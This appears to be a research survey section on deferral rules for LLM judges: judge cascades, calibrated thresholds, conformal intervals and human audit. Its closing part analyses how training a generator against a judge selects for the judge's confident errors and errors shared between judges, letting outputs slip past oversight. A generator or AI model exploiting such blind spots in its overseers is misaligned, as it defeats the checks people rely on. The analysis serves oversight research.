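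Jung and colleagues apply the procedure to a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B judges every item, GPT-3.5-turbo judges those on which Mistral-7B's confidence is below its threshold, and GPT-4-turbo judges those on which GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence is also too low. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is below its own threshold, the item gets no verdict. They fit each judge's threshold only on the sample items that reach that judge, using δ/3 instead of δ so that the three chances of failure add up to at most δ. This stricter limit raises the minimum number of error-free verdicts needed to set each threshold from 22 to 33.

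Researchers tested the cascade on pairs of summaries from TL;DR, with a target of 90% agreement, δ = 10% and 500 labelled pairs, and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Coverage is the share of items on which the rule accepts a verdict.

| Rule | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, every verdict accepted | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of 0.9 taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% |
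| Cascade, confidence of 0.9 taken at face value | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, threshold from the observed error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, thresholds from the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The full procedure met the target about as often as the theory guarantees. Without the bound, a threshold chosen so that the observed error rate fell just within the limit missed the target about half the time, as expected.

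The 42.0% for GPT-4-turbo is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If 90% of the verdicts on 89.6% of the items were right, the judge would be right on at least 80.6% of all items, but its reported accuracy on TL;DR is 76% to 79%. On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85%, taking confidence at face value covered 95.2% of items and met the target in 0.1% of runs. The cascade covered 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of runs.

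Whether the cascade saves money depends on how many prompts each judge gets. With five simulated annotators on Chatbot Arena, it cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4-turbo call on every item. With one annotator, it cost 0.66 times as much as that call, and coverage fell only to 60.9%. Neither figure includes the cost of having people judge the remaining items.

Jung and colleagues also tested how the cascade performs when new items differ from the sample used to set its thresholds. They randomly divided the chatbots in Chatbot Arena into two groups, fitted the thresholds on one group's responses and tested them on the other's. The cascade still met its 85% target in 91.0% of runs, with coverage of 55.4%. The shift between groups was mild, because a random split makes neither group systematically stronger and no chatbot had been trained against the judges.

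### A cheap judge backed by GPT-6 Astra

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a two-stage cascade with more recent models. The first judge is JEV, a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV judges each pair of responses in both orders, and the average of the two probabilities gives the verdict and its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to GPT-6 Astra, whose verdict replaces JEV's. JEV costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

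For the first two rows of the table, the researchers used 96 labelled pairs to set a threshold of 0.9, then simulated the cascade on other pairs from the same benchmarks. For the last two rows, they wrote down the protocol in advance, set the threshold for each test using 100 labelled pairs, and ran the cascade live. These live tests used new pairs from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) and from the part of JudgeBench that uses Claude's answers.

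| Test | Threshold | JEV alone | Cascade | GPT-6 Astra alone | Sent to GPT-6 Astra | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340 pairs) | 0.90 | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o answers (270) | 0.90 | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE correctness (400) | 0.95 | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude answers (170) | 0.99 | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

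In the live test, the pairs sent to GPT-6 Astra included 93% of JEV's errors. The cascade kept GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on both new sets, but where JEV was weak, this required calling GPT-6 Astra on most pairs. On RewardBench, the cascade was more accurate than either judge alone, because the two judges make partly different mistakes and JEV's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong.

Li and colleagues had the same problem with observed error rates as Jung's team. They repeatedly drew small labelled samples and chose the cheapest threshold that appeared to lose at most two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 Astra. On the remaining pairs, the loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of draws. When they required a lower confidence bound to stay within two points, that share fell to about 5% with 96 labels.

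A threshold chosen on a mixed sample can also work badly for one kind of task in it. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the second judge, the 96 labelled pairs led to a threshold of 0.7, which gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs came from JudgeBench. Choosing a separate threshold for each kind of task avoids this problem.

### Deferral during training and to human reviewers

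Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, used deferral in reinforcement learning. A small reward model first compares two responses without writing any text. When the reward model is uncertain, DeepSeek-R1 reasons about the pair and decides.

Xu and colleagues use an uncertainty score that measures how far a pair lies from the reward model's training data, not the probability of a verdict. They reason that a stronger judge helps with unfamiliar pairs but not much with pairs on which people disagree, so they defer a pair only when it is unfamiliar.

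To test whether the score picks the right pairs, they compared it with sending the same number of random pairs to DeepSeek-R1:

| Test | No deferral | Random pairs | Uncertain pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 43% deferred | 87.3% | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench, 44% deferred | 68.0% | 77.1% | 81.9% | 88.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 made a difference on pairs selected by the uncertainty score, but the benefit in training was smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a win rate of 24.5% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests on which a language model grades the answers. Training with the reward model alone raised the win rate to 28.1%. Deferring about 18% of comparisons raised it to 29.8% when the uncertain ones were deferred and to 28.5% when the deferred comparisons were chosen at random. Deferring 6% at random gave 26.5%, lower than the 28.1% without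 deferral, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

Qi and colleagues tested a rule that sends a judge's low-confidence verdicts to people for review. GPT-5.4-mini was the judge on three of Indeed's checks of AI-generated text, and they measured its confidence with VERDI, their score based on the judge's written reasoning. The rule flagged 17% to 23% of verdicts, which included 71% to 88% of the errors. Accuracy was 95% to 97% on the unflagged verdicts, compared with 83% to 88% on all verdicts.

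These figures may be somewhat optimistic because Qi and colleagues used the threshold that best separated right verdicts from wrong ones, and they report no test of it on new verdicts. The rule also misses errors with consistent reasoning, since VERDI can't detect them.

### Intervals around ratings

When a judge gives a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict, *conformal prediction* can put an interval around it. In the simplest version, the developer measures how far the judge's ratings are from human ratings on n labelled items and sorts these errors. The half-width q is the error at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the smallest, and each new rating ŷ gets the interval

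$$[\,\hat y-q,\ \hat y+q\,]$$

With 99 labelled items and α = 10%, q is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 0.8, a judge's rating of 4 becomes an interval from 3.2 to 4.8. Averaged over labelled samples, these intervals contain the human rating at least 90% of the time, provided the labelled and new items are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order.

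An interval's width can help show which ratings to defer only if it varies from rating to rating. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested nine methods that vary the width based on the judge's token scores for the possible ratings. The table shows three of them with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Each cell gives the average width, on a scale that spans four points, and the share of intervals that contained the human rating.

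| Method | Summaries: consistency | Summaries: coherence | Reasoning: DROP | Reasoning: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQR | 1.15 / 94.2% | 2.87 / 93.2% | 3.82 / 96.7% | 3.53 / 95.7% |
| R2CCP | 0.69 / 90.9% | 2.62 / 89.6% | 2.43 / 84.7% | 2.15 / 85.1% |
| CHR | 0.67 / 89.0% | 2.41 / 83.0% | 1.86 / 68.9% | 1.98 / 78.7% |

The intervals for consistency are narrow enough to be useful. On the reasoning tasks, the methods either missed the 90% target or gave intervals covering nearly the whole scale. Extending each interval to the nearest possible ratings brought most methods to about 90%, but CHR reached only 78.9% on DROP.

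Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning sets, with about 200 items each, were too small. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because the guarantee holds on average for any sample size and they averaged their results over 30 random splits. Some methods may have used the same labels to fit the model and to set the width, which would violate the guarantee's conditions.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of three judges with a weighted average, then widens the result using further labels. In theory, this restores the 90% guarantee. But with CHR on CosmosQA, a reading comprehension task, the combined intervals contained the human rating only 74.0% of the time, about the same as the unweighted average for the three judges separately (74.1%). Most of the other results were also close to the judges' average, so combining the intervals seems to have added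 little.

A developer could defer ratings with wide intervals, as Sheng and colleagues suggest, but neither study measured how many bad ratings this would catch.

### Can deferral replace a judge that resists attacks?

A judge will often be weaker and cheaper than the AI system it oversees. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the judge should therefore seek further guidance when it needs to, which requires well-calibrated uncertainty. If this worked on every response, developers wouldn't need a judge that resists every attack, only one that has low confidence when it is wrong.

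Optimizing against a judge's scores, however, selects for its confident mistakes. Suppose a judge confidently accepts 2% of wrong solutions and is unsure about the rest, which a deferral rule sends for review. If a generator writes 64 wrong solutions to a hard problem and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, the rule has a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of accepting it without review.

Reinforcement learning can make wrong solutions that the weaker judge confidently accepts more common. If the stronger judge gives low rewards to the wrong solutions it reviews, the only wrong solutions that still earn high rewards are those the weaker judge accepted with confidence. Training then pushes the generator towards them.

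Li and colleagues provide some evidence that confident errors are easy to find. Among JEV's verdicts on RM-Bench with a confidence of 0.9 or more, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was more elaborately written, compared with 7.9% when the worse answer was. Nobody had optimized these answers against JEV, but a generator could easily learn to write elaborately. A threshold of 0.99 would have matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate, but only by deferring 76% of them.

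In another test, JEV judged whether free-form answers contained false claims, without reference text. It was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.498), so no confidence threshold would have helped.

There is less evidence from training itself. In Wang's experiments, judges accepted more wrong solutions after training, but the results don't show how many of those solutions would have passed a strict threshold. Xu and colleagues trained a generator against a judge that could defer, but they measured the result on benchmarks graded by language models and did not count confident errors. Their unfamiliarity score might flag strange responses that a verdict probability would miss, but it would probably help less with fluent solutions that contain ordinary mistakes, the kind that most often fooled Wang's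 judges.

Jung and colleagues' guarantee doesn't solve this problem either, because training a generator on the judge's scores changes the population of responses. Deferral alone therefore can't replace a robust judge during such training, and the confident verdicts also need to be checked.

A developer can label new responses during training and refit the threshold. In the example above, 100 labelled verdicts with five errors were enough to support a limit of 10%. But the new guarantee covers only the generator that wrote those responses, so it stops applying as further training changes the generator. Each refit also has its own 10% chance of failure.

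The labels have to cover confident verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using DeepSeek-R1's verdicts to keep training the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 judges only the uncertain pairs, so its verdicts would provide no direct information about confident errors. The closest evidence comes from Dandapanthula and colleagues' experiment with clinical notes, where eight well-chosen labels kept a generator from learning to invent vital signs. That experiment used the labels to correct the judge before training, not to correct a threshold during training.

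A person can audit a random sample of the accepted verdicts. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, they need to check 29 verdicts if 10% of accepted verdicts are wrong, 299 if 1% are, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. Finding an exploit while it is rare therefore takes many more checks than finding it once it has become common. In training, an exploit that earns high rewards tends to become common, so an audit should eventually find it, but only after the generator has started to learn it.

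This arithmetic assumes that the auditor recognizes every error, and none of the trials in this section ran such an audit. Li and colleagues had a person recheck 183 items, but they chose 163 of them because at least one of the two judges disagreed with the benchmark's label. A sample chosen this way includes few cases where both judges and the label are wrong together.

A cascade sends the stronger judge only the items on which the weaker judge isn't confident, so the stronger judge can't correct the weaker judge's confident mistakes, even if the two make very different errors. Correcting them would require running the stronger judge on those items too, which would give up most of the savings.

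A second judge may make the same mistakes as the first. On JudgeBench, JEV made 75 errors and GPT-6 Astra made 24, and they had 15 errors in common. If their errors were independent, they would share about five. The overlap was much greater where JEV was most confident. Across three benchmarks, JEV gave a confidence of 1 on 2,332 items and was wrong on about 50 of them, but the two judges were either both right or both wrong on all but two items. Consulting GPT-6 Astra on these items would therefore have corrected at most two of JEV's errors.

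Many of these shared errors are probably mistakes in the benchmark's labels. A person rechecked 26 answers from HaluEval, a test of factual accuracy, that both judges had supposedly got wrong, and found that the evidence contradicted the label in 24. But Li and colleagues also cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors.

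These comparisons use responses that no one had optimized against either judge. A generator trained to win both judges' approval is rewarded for finding errors they share, and one trained against a single judge may find some too. In experiments by Liu, Yu and colleagues, a generator trained only against a small judge learned to write text that also misled the much larger gpt-oss-120b.
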